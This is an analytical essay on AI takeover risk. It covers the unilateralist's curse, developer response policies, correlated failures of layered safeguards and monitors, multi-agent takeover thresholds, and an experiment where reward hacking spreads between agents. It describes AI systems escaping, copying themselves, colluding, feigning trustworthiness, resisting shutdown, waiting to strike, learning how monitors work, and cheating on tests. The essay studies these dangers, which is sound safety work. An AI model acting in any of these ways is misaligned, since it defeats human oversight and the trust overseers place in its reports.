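Because of the unilateralist's curse, every additional developer able to build such a system adds a chance of failure, even if all of them mean well. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, if V is the true value of a harmful initiative and F is the cumulative distribution of the agents' independent errors, then

P(one agent wrongly goes ahead) = 1 − F(−V)

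P(at least one of N wrongly goes ahead) = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

For AI, the initiative could be the release of a system that might be able to take over. If the true value of release is V = −1 and developers' estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1, at least one of ten developers would mistakenly release the system about 82% of the time.

The release depends on the highest estimate, and the expected error in that estimate increases with the size of the group, even though the average of independent estimates tends to become more accurate. The most optimistic developer therefore decides for everyone, and being the most optimistic is a sign that it may be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues show that agents can correct for this without talking to one another. Each asks how good the initiative would be if everyone else had judged it harmful, and so requires a higher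 estimate before acting. In their example, the best threshold rises from zero for a lone agent to 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. To apply this correction, a developer would need to know roughly how many others face the same choice, and would have to hold back when its own evidence looked good.

Developers also differ in how careful they are. Suppose that, of ten developers, nine each have a 1% chance of causing a takeover and one has a 20% chance. If these risks are independent, the total risk is about 27%. Halving the risk at all nine careful developers would reduce the total only to 24%, while halving it at the careless one would reduce it to 18%. Competition can make a developer careless even when it understands the danger. Critch and Krueger argue that in a race, teams may move resources from safety to capability, and that hurried work makes accidental or unauthorised release more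 likely.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, argues that acting without general consent usually does more good than harm. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their case for conformity. They do give examples of harm, such as the landowner who started a plague of rabbits in Australia by releasing a dozen or two in 1859. The reply is a fair warning against letting any objector veto new research. It is less convincing about takeover, because the historical record contains only mistakes that humanity survived, and the benefits of many successful risks can't make up for one failure that leaves nobody able to try again.

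### Repeated attempts

The same formula seems to apply within one company. *Safety Cases* divides a developer's deployment into subsystems, such as an AI agent together with the models that monitor it. Developers first estimate the risk that any one subsystem causes a catastrophe without meaningful help from the others.

The paper rejects the any-failure formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, for this risk because developers can react to failed attempts. In its simplest example of a response policy, a developer that sees a clear and competent attempt immediately withdraws all its AI systems until it has made a new case for their safety. Under this policy, a catastrophe happens only if at least one subsystem makes a competent attempt and an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one.

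Suppose there are up to twenty attempts, and each succeeds with probability 0.1. If they are independent and nobody reacts to the failures, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. If the developer always catches the first failed attempt and stops all later ones, the risk is 0.1. The table shows the risk when the developer notices only some of the failures.

| Share of failed attempts that the developer catches | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
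|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.18 |
| All | 0.10 |

With no limit on the number of attempts, the formula in *Safety Cases* is

P(success before capture) = P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)].

If the developer catches half of the failures, each attempt has a 0.1 chance of succeeding and a 0.45 chance of being caught, so the system's chance of succeeding before it is caught is 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. Catching even half of the failures therefore removes most of the extra risk from repeated attempts.

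These figures are too optimistic if the system learns. An attempt that fails unnoticed may reveal how the monitoring works, making the next one more likely to succeed. To account for this, *Safety Cases* suggests giving the AI a generous number of practice attempts before measuring its success rate. The paper also recommends assuming that the AI will use the best strategy available to it in any attempt, since testing against an attacker that isn't trying its hardest would overstate safety.

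A developer can respond this way only if the attempts come one after another, with enough time between them to notice and understand a failure. Twenty copies acting at once could bring the risk back up to 0.88, if their chances of success really were independent. The developer must also be able to shut the system down. A failed takeover might still leave a copy of the weights on someone else's computers, where withdrawing the product would have no effect.

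Then the developer has to be willing to stop, which could mean losing its main source of revenue. It may be tempted to explain a takeover attempt as a bug, fix it and carry on. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) lists agents escaping sandboxes, hacking companies and probing government websites among recent events. None of these was a takeover attempt of the kind in the example, and AI companies still sell agents. The events show that people can notice serious misbehaviour before a catastrophe, but they don't show whether anyone would shut everything down after a clearer warning.

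One developer's response may not protect the others. If each of ten developers stops only after its own first failure, and each faces at least one attempt, the risk is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. Reducing the risk back to 0.1 would require all ten to stop after the first failure at any of them, which is a much stronger commitment because nine would be giving up business over a competitor's accident.

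Even perfect detection helps little if the first attempt is likely to succeed. A system that understood its situation could wait until its chance of success was 0.9, and stopping the second attempt would then leave the risk at 0.9. Yudkowsky worries about this case. The response policy works best with impatient or clumsy systems, and with systems that expect to lose their chance by waiting, for instance because the developer plans to replace them.

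### Could one system outmatch everyone else?

Carlsmith thinks it isn't obvious that any AI will ever have a unilateral decisive strategic advantage, and he thinks people should try to prevent this. That would require the world to stay strong enough relative to each AI agent, which would be difficult if one system could quickly gain power by copying or improving itself, or if it started far ahead of the rest.

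An AI system would not need to be better than people at everything to take over. A virus can kill an animal without being more intelligent than it, because the virus only has to get past the immune system. Critch and Krueger call AI "prepotent" if it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of humans could stop it, even if they all agreed to. They describe three abilities that might be enough: outdoing the world's scientists and engineers, copying itself and using up resources too quickly for people to intervene, and manipulating nations into giving up control. They also note that a system could become unstoppable without changing at all, if a war or some other disaster weakened everyone else.

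The usual argument for a single winner relies on rapid self-improvement. AI does a growing share of AI research, the improved AI does the next round of research faster, and the leading system pulls away. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) observed in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of each other in capabilities, but she argues that the leading company could gain unprecedented power, particularly after an "intelligence explosion" of this kind.

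The advantage from a lead of a few months depends on the speed of progress. If some measure of ability doubles every 3.6 months, a developer three months ahead leads by a factor of about 1.8. If the doubling time fell to 0.6 months, a three-month lead would be a factor of 32. But if rivals also became six times faster, they could cover the same ground in half a month, and the leader's advantage would be no greater than before. Faster progress helps one system outgrow the rest only if the others can't get the same acceleration, perhaps because the leader keeps its best model for its own research or has far more computing power.

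Defenders can use AI too. Cotra compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars, and notes that developers already have to use AI to find and fix software flaws quickly enough. Carlsmith adds that some of the protection could come from AI tools that are not agents, from technology whose workings people can verify, and from fields where defence is easier than attack. But if the main protection against one powerful agent is other powerful agents, those agents may be able to take over together, so the danger would remain even without a single point of failure.

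Steckler thinks that seizing hard power (control by force) is much more difficult than takeover stories suggest. He quotes another post by Cotra, in which AI agents first gain control of the company that runs them and of the development of future systems. By then, governments and militaries may depend completely on those systems, so the AI would not have to defeat an army from outside.

Cotra's story makes takeover more plausible, but it also makes "one failure is enough" a less accurate description of the whole route. Many governments and companies would first have to make themselves dependent on the same system, without keeping a way to operate when it fails. One misaligned system might be enough after that, but before then it could do serious damage and still lose. Keeping different suppliers, and some weapons and infrastructure that work without AI, could therefore mean that one misaligned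 system is not enough, even if no one made the AI itself safer.

To take over, a system would also have to turn its lead in AI into economic or military power. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that winning the AI race does not guarantee economic or military benefits, and that a competitor needs a plan for turning capability into an advantage. The report is about competition between people, but a misaligned system would face a similar problem because it would need factories, energy and ways of using force. A sufficiently capable system might be much better than people at solving that problem. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes a contest between the United States and China in which private laboratories increasingly rival states in power and reach. For now, then, there are several powerful actors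 who could oppose a system that one of them lost control of.

### The pace of progress

Progress in AI is fast and, on several measures, speeding up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured models' time horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report from November. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

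The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Success on software tasks may not carry over to running a takeover, which would require judgement in situations that no one had tested. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics,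 where computers can check answers and training is easier. Software skill is still relevant, because a system could use it to break into other computers or to improve AI.

Evidence about self-improvement bears more directly on whether one system could pull ahead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounts for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.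 A doubling is large, but it is far from the runaway growth that would make a three-month lead decisive.

The other striking figure comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's record for 13 models since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that a logarithmic version of the measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

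A forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests a less dramatic explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of accumulated improvements at once. If that is right, the steep part of the curve is temporary. It could also mean that OpenAI was catching up after falling behind in pretraining, which would make power more evenly distributed. We can't tell from one company's curve whether it is extending a lead or catching up.

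Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in December, and it falls over time too. But Kaplan (2026) warns in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different capabilities.

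These measurements compare models with tasks, text or earlier models, so they don't measure a unilateral advantage, which is one system's advantage over everybody who would resist it, including people with almost equally good AI. Time horizons could keep doubling every few months without any company gaining on the others, and a dangerous gap could open between a secret model and public ones without appearing in any public test. To judge whether one system could take over, outsiders would need to know how far the best internal model is ahead of the models available to defenders, how much computing power it could control, and how long it could act before anyone shut it down.

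## Layered safeguards that must all fail

Some harms can happen only if every protection against them fails. Engineers call such layers of protection defence in depth, and often picture them as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes in all the slices line up. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) suggested several independent, overlapping layers for general-purpose AI. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers were adopting the approach across training, deployment and monitoring by November 2025.

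Dung and Mai contrast defence in depth with an older hope of finding one extremely dependable solution to alignment. They prefer layers because no known technique is reliable enough to guard against catastrophe on its own. But as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". That depends on how often the layer fails at the same time as the others.

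### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, apply the Swiss cheese model to humanity as a whole. They start from a two-step argument for doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each step can fail in two ways, which gives four "survival stories":

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
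- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some of these systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

"Destroy" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The period considered is a few thousand years.

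Cappelen and colleagues think each story faces serious difficulties. They cite recent progress, the money and talent going into AI, and the prospect of AI improving itself as reasons to doubt a technical plateau. They add that millions of merely human-level systems might be dangerous enough if they ran much of the economy and many weapons. A ban would need worldwide agreement among parties who each gain by continuing to develop AI.

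Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use "alignment" to mean only that AI has no interest in destroying humanity. Even so, competition for resources and human attempts to control AI could give it a reason for conflict. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that they have not shown that such conflict would be destructive, since countries often have conflicting aims without destroying one another. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that countries deter one another because their powers are comparable, and that humanity might have no way to deter a vastly stronger AI. They also stress that they claim only a substantial chance that alignment fails.

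Oversight has to keep working for as long as dangerous systems exist. If it had an independent 0.1% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand years would be 63%. So although all four layers must fail, a single failure may be enough to break one of them. A ban could fail because one country ignores it, and the alignment layer could fail because of one extremely powerful system with the wrong goals.

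A takeover by a single AI system therefore fits this taxonomy too. It can happen if any one developer fails, but only if all four survival stories fail. Knowing the number of layers is therefore little help in working out how many companies have to make a mistake.

### Multiplying the four chances

Cappelen and colleagues compare humanity's position to a series of up to four coin tosses. Heads on the first coin means survival. Tails means tossing the second, and so on, and humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails. Writing T, C, A and O for the failure of the technical plateau, the cultural plateau, alignment and oversight, they calculate

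P(destruction) = P(T) × P(C given T) × P(A given T and C) × P(O given T, C and A).

The table gives their examples. The middle columns hold the chance that each layer succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0001 |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
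| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.216 |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4788 |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6561 |

Multiplication magnifies disagreements. The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each layer, and by a factor of 6,561 on the probability of destruction. (The paper applies that last figure to the chance of survival, which is a slip. The two chances of survival, 0.9999 and 0.3439, differ by a factor of about three.)

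Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. To keep the risk at or below 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance would have to give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of working. They consider the strong optimist's confidence unreasonable, given the difficulties each story faces.

As with Carlsmith's premises, the formula works even if the layers aren't independent, but people may put the wrong numbers into it. The number for oversight should be the chance that oversight works in a future where science set no limit, a ban failed and the systems are misaligned, which is probably a worse future than average.

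Some shared causes are easy to name. A race between companies or countries makes a ban harder to agree, and it also leaves less time for work on alignment and oversight. Suppose the technical plateau depends only on science, while the other three layers depend on how well governments and companies cooperate. In half of possible futures they cooperate well, and each of the three layers fails with probability 0.2. In the other half they cooperate badly, and each fails with probability 0.8. Each layer still fails half the time on average, as the moderate optimist assumes, but all three fail with probability

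0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.26.

The probability of destruction is then 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.13, about twice the moderate optimist's figure. The correct entries for that row would be 0.5 for each plateau, 0.32 for alignment and 0.24 for oversight. If the three layers always failed together, the probability would be 0.25. Grossi (2025) also argues in *What are the odds?* that, for someone with no reason to favour any outcome, the structural relationships between the layers make destruction more likely than it first seems.

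When one layer succeeds, it can also weaken another. In an example from Cappelen and colleagues, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes to stop AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system bypasses the old technology and destroys humanity. They propose preparing to use any accident as a way to win support for a ban, but they don't suggest causing one.

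In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung argues that the method may overestimate the danger because the list of survival stories could be incomplete. For example, many powerful misaligned systems might keep one another in check. He treats the result as an upper bound and would pair it with a lower bound from arguments like Carlsmith's, which describe a particular route to disaster and may miss others. Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that their list could be incomplete, but doubt that they have missed much. However, the result is an upper bound only if the four numbers are right, and neglecting shared causes could easily make it too low.

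### Vredenburgh's objection

Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, questions whether the danger ends when one layer holds. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, she argues that the model covers only decisive risks, in which an agent or a coordinated group causes a sudden disaster. It leaves out accumulative risks, in which widespread use of AI gradually weakens connected systems until a shock brings them down. Even if a technical plateau kept AI from becoming extremely powerful, AI could still spread through the economy, government and the armed forces and make them fragile.

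She compares this to financial crises. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash, but they could borrow from one another when they ran short until the system reached a tipping point, so their problems didn't lead to stricter rules. If AI weakens institutions in a similar way, there may be no early accident to prompt a ban. She suggests measuring society's resilience directly, as central banks now measure the resilience of banks with stress tests.

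She also doubts that the precautionary principle would lead governments to act. Roughly, the principle is to avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. One more deployment adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, so the principle permits it. All the deployments together might be too dangerous, but the principle doesn't specify whether to judge them one at a time or together.

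Cappelen and colleagues reply that their long time horizon already covers slow disasters. If fairly weak AI systems led to extinction over hundreds of years, they would have been powerful enough to destroy humanity, so by definition there would have been no technical plateau. On the precautionary principle, they argue that each year of development makes later development harder to stop, and that an ideal decision-maker would take this into account. At some point the growing risk would cross the principle's threshold, even if nobody could say exactly when.

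The first reply keeps the multiplication valid but makes a technical plateau harder to achieve, because AI progress would have to stop before the systems could do even slow, cumulative damage. Anyone who accepts the reply should therefore lower the first number in their row of the table. If the moderate optimist cut it from 0.5 to 0.2, the probability of destruction would rise from 6.25% to 10%.

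### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

A developer's safeguards are easier to list than humanity's, and people can test at least some of them. Dung and Mai asked whether the main techniques for aligning AI would fail in the same conditions. They chose seven:

- **Human feedback (RLHF):** people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer.
- **AI feedback (RLAIF):** another AI model does some or all of the rating, following written principles.
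- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, which may learn to do better than its supervisor.
- **Debate:** AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjust them.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals.
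- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then uses the combined results to train stronger ones.

They then chose seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety:

- **Cost:** developers can't or won't pay what safety costs, often in lost performance.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
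- **Deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- **Collusion:** AI systems work together against their overseers.
- **Spread:** training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave widely. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
- **Checking:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** a model extends its alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways.

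Dung and Mai rated each combination using arguments and published research, and ran no experiments. For instance, they judged that cost is no obstacle to human feedback, because companies want it for commercial reasons anyway, and that AI feedback is open to collusion, because one AI system rates another. In the table, "weak" means they consider the technique vulnerable, a dash means they don't, and a question mark means it is unclear.

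| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spread | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | – | weak | weak | – | weak | weak | weak |
| AI feedback | – | weak | weak | weak | weak | weak | weak |
| Weak-to-strong | – | weak | weak | weak | weak | weak | weak |
| Debate | ? | weak | – | weak | weak | weak | weak |
| Representation engineering | – | – | weak | – | – | – | weak |
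| Scientist AI | weak | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | weak | – | – | – | – | – | weak |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows in the table, and both are weak everywhere that human feedback is. If the table is right, adding them to human feedback covers none of its weaknesses. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to two features the techniques share. All three adjust a conventionally pretrained model, and all three assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it.

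Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since dangerous generalisation is the only weakness they share in the table. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses, but Dung and Mai think private companies are unlikely to pay for them because they fear falling behind.

A developer can't simply use all seven techniques, because only four combine easily with today's training methods: human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering. All four are weak against early deception and dangerous generalisation, so either condition could make all four fail together. Debate might protect against deception, but Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general system that used it.

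The paper calls its analysis highly exploratory and uncertain, and its text and table disagree in places. The text treats capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, while the table has a question mark there. The text also says that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as prone to neither. One passage says that representation engineering is not prone to dangerous generalisation, which the table marks as a weakness. If that passage were right, Debate and representation engineering would share no marked weakness.

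The ratings also don't include probabilities, so a technique with five weaknesses that rarely matter could be safer than one with a single weakness that matters often. Dung and Mai looked for failure modes that could affect many techniques and set aside those specific to one. They also left out monitoring and other protections that work even when a model is imperfectly aligned. Both choices may make the safeguards in a developer's full set look more alike than they are.

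### How many layers a stack is worth

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a narrower kind of safeguard, which checks an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. One layer was a set of fixed rules that looked for patterns in the action's text, and the others were AI models acting as judges. Yang ran them on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which they should have blocked.

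Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, they would both have missed the same 1.1% or so of the actions, but they both missed the same 5.2%. The rules missed 13.4%. The rules and one of those judges both missed the same 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

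n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two judges, n is ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or about 1.3. Under a stricter count, in which referring an action to a human doesn't count as stopping it, any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers and all four together about 1.65. The rules plus one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1.

Using judges from different companies helped little. Making a layer more accurate didn't necessarily help either. For example, adding more rules cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but the new rules caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed.

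Nobody was trying to get past these checks, so they could fail more often in a real attack. The rules missed more than half of the dangerous actions in a test set from areas they were not written for. Yang also had too little data to establish that the rules and the judges fail independently, although the tests detected no link between their failures.

Software engineers have seen the same pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs that people had written independently failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. It also cites a newer study of code from twelve AI models, in which a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. Other research it cites found that models' errors become more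 correlated as they become more capable, which suggests that AI judges could add less protection over time.

When safeguards rely on similar AI models or training methods, many layers may protect only about as well as a few independent ones. Ten AI monitors, for example, may do no better than two or three independent monitors, or even fewer. Adding a different kind of mechanism can help much more, if it does the task well. But *SAGE* (2026) proves that when an event that defeats every layer at once is already too likely, only making that event less likely helps.

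Developers usually report each safeguard's success rate separately, and these rates don show how often safeguards fail together. To find out how many layers a developer really has, testers would need to run every safeguard on the same cases and publish which ones failed together. The tests would need to include some in which skilled people try to defeat the full set of safeguards. Records of near misses would also help if they listed every safeguard that failed and the one that held.

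Very low joint failure rates would still be hard to confirm. On one of Yang's three sets, every pairing of the rules with a judge caught all 129 dangerous actions, but with so few cases the true joint failure rate could still be about 2%. Supporting a claim of one in a million would take about three million independent cases without a joint failure. Even that many ordinary cases might include none in which a model has learned to deceive its testers, which is when all four of the easily combined alignment techniques are weak.

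## Takeover by many AI systems

Several AI systems acting at around the same time might be strong enough to take over, even if no single system ever is, so this scenario is a threshold condition. The unit is an AI agent, and like-minded copies of one model count as a single agent. An agent fails when it seeks power in ways that weaken people's control over the world.

### Three advantages that only groups have

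Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* describes three kinds of decisive strategic advantage that a set of AI agents could have even if none of them had a unilateral one:

- **Coordination advantage:** the agents would succeed if they worked together to take over, and they are able to work together.
- **Short-term correlation advantage:** nearly all humans would lose power if the agents all sought power in harmful ways within a fairly short period, even without coordinating.
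- **Long-term correlation advantage:** the same would happen if the agents did this over a fairly long period.

To illustrate correlation, Carlsmith imagines an agent that escapes from an AI company and copies itself across server farms in one country. Later, a second agent does the same in another country, perhaps without knowing about the first. If this happens often enough and people can't contain it, they could lose power to agents that never worked together and might be fighting each other.

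| Advantage | What has to go wrong | Time to correct it | Ways to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Enough agents choose to take over and work together | Perhaps very little, since the agents can choose their moment | Rely less on AI agents to restrain one another, and block their private communication |
| Short-term correlation | Enough agents seek power in the same short period, each for its own reasons | Perhaps days | Avoid giving many agents the same reason to act at once, and keep the ability to recover |
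| Long-term correlation | Enough agents seek power over a long period | Perhaps months between cases | Notice and contain each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks the short-term correlation advantage is the hardest of the three to avoid, because stopping agents from communicating doesn't remove it. The long-term advantage is easier to avoid but more worrying if it exists, because failures could then add up even when they are far apart.

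How quickly people contain escaped agents can determine whether too many are uncontained at once. Suppose that agents escape independently, six times a year on average, and that three uncontained escapes at once would be too many. If people need a month to contain each one, the chance that at least three are uncontained at any given moment is about 1.4%. If they need six months, the chance is about 58%, even though the agents are no more dangerous.

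### Using AI systems to restrain one another

Defending against AI may require more AI, for instance to supervise an assistant whose work no person can follow. Carlsmith argues that this protection can create the coordination advantage. Suppose people build agent A, and only agents B, C and D are strong enough to stop it from taking over. Then no single agent can take over, but the four together may be stronger than everyone else.

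This doesn't follow automatically, because the agents also have to be able to coordinate, and they might lack the unmonitored channel they need. Carlsmith thinks that preventing coordination is a neglected research area and could be an important defence against systems that are only somewhat more capable than people. He doubts that it would hold against far more capable agents working in settings that people don't understand.

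In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) expects AI systems to become able to take over collectively even if all goes well. He describes a future in which they run factories, write most code and would fight any war, and in which other AI systems catch most of their bad behaviour. In his optimistic version, people let AI systems gain this ability only once they are confident that the systems wouldn't use it. In 2023, he thought humanity would probably be fine if every system trained with deep learning turned against it at once. Companies have since given AI agents much more to do, so that judgement may no longer hold.

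### A correlated automation failure

In an earlier essay, *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano explained how many systems could fail together without having planned to. Training searches through a huge number of possible behaviors and keeps those that score well. Some of the resulting systems might be "influence-seeking", or trying to expand their own influence. They would score well because pleasing the trainers is a good way to gain influence. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy wouldn't remove them, since they would have good reason to seem trustworthy.

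Christiano doesn't know how common influence-seeking systems would be, though he finds it very plausible that they would appear by default. One reason for hope is that training changes a system gradually, so it may already be doing roughly what people want before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score.

At first, influence-seeking systems gain power by being useful. Now and then one fails badly. For example, an automated company might steal money, or an automated police system might resist being shut down. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay for a more thorough solution.

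Eventually the world depends on AI so much that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. A war, natural disaster or major cyberattack then triggers such failures. Influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because they now have more to gain from holding power after the catastrophe than from keeping the trust of existing institutions. Other systems malfunction because conditions no longer resemble those in their training. Each failure adds to the disruption, which causes more failures, and frightened people make mistakes as well.

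The defences meant to catch misbehaviour may fail too. Christiano calls them "immune systems" and points out that they need to understand more than the systems they police. If people can't keep up, they have to automate the defences, and the same kind of training could make them influence-seeking as well. Recovery would be harder than after an ordinary accident, because people would face powerful systems that they probably couldn't remove.

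There might be no visible disaster. In another version of the story, military leaders give an order and their automated forces do not carry it out. The leaders try to respond, but they depend on the same machines to do so.

Carlsmith suggests that, even without a shock, one agent's open attempt at takeover could prompt others to join, because they want a share of the power if it succeeds or expect tighter controls if it fails. Small differences in the agents' willingness to join could then determine whether the takeover succeeds. Suppose ten agents have equal power and a takeover needs six. The first agent will act alone, the second will act once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on. The first agent's attempt then brings in all ten. If the only change is that the second agent waits for two others, no one joins the first and the takeover fails. Measuring the agents' average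 willingness would barely distinguish the two cases.

### A share of power, not a number of systems

The formula for at least k of n failures treats every unit as equal, but AI agents could differ enormously in what they control. A better version gives agent i a share of power wᵢ and says that a takeover succeeds if

Σ wᵢ > T, adding up the agents that take part,

where T is the share needed. Suppose T is 50%. One agent has 30% of the power, another has 25%, and a thousand small ones divide the remaining 45%. The two large agents can take over between them, while all thousand small ones together can't.

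T also depends on what everyone else does. If agents with 30% of the power attempt a takeover and people and agents with 50% resist, the attempt will probably fail. If defending agents with 15% then switch sides, the attackers have 45% and the defenders 35%. Switching sides weakens the defence by as much as it strengthens the attack, so an AI monitor that joins the systems it watches does more damage than one that merely stops working.

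These shares are hard to measure, because power includes computing capacity, weapons, money and access to other people's systems, and the value of each depends on the situation. But the calculation shows how the threshold could fall without any AI system becoming less trustworthy, because each time people give up the ability to run something without AI, a smaller share of total power is available to resist a takeover.

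### How cheating spreads between agents

No one has observed a takeover by many AI systems, so the best evidence on whether their failures are correlated comes from milder misbehaviour. One well-studied kind is reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The design and analysis of each experiment were fixed in advance.

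The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so any correct program would fail it. Their instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests. An agent could submit a correct program and fail, stop and report the problem, or cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer needed to pass the test.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams where they could see their teammates' earlier submissions and which ones had been accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

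This is a very strong correlation. If each of sixteen agents had an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least half would cheat would be about one in 220,000. If each had a 94% chance after seeing a teammate's cheat, at least half would almost certainly cheat. A developer that tested the agents one at a time would see only the 7% rate.

Even with no example to copy, 33% of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions explaining that programs would be accepted if they passed the visible tests. Adding that sentence made 30 of 68 lone agents cheat, whereas without it only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. Many agents therefore failed together because they had read the same instructions.

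Catching a cheat didn't fully stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected work cheated too. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may seem to give permission, and that any cheat shows the agent a method that works. The second effect could explain why agents copied even rejected cheats.

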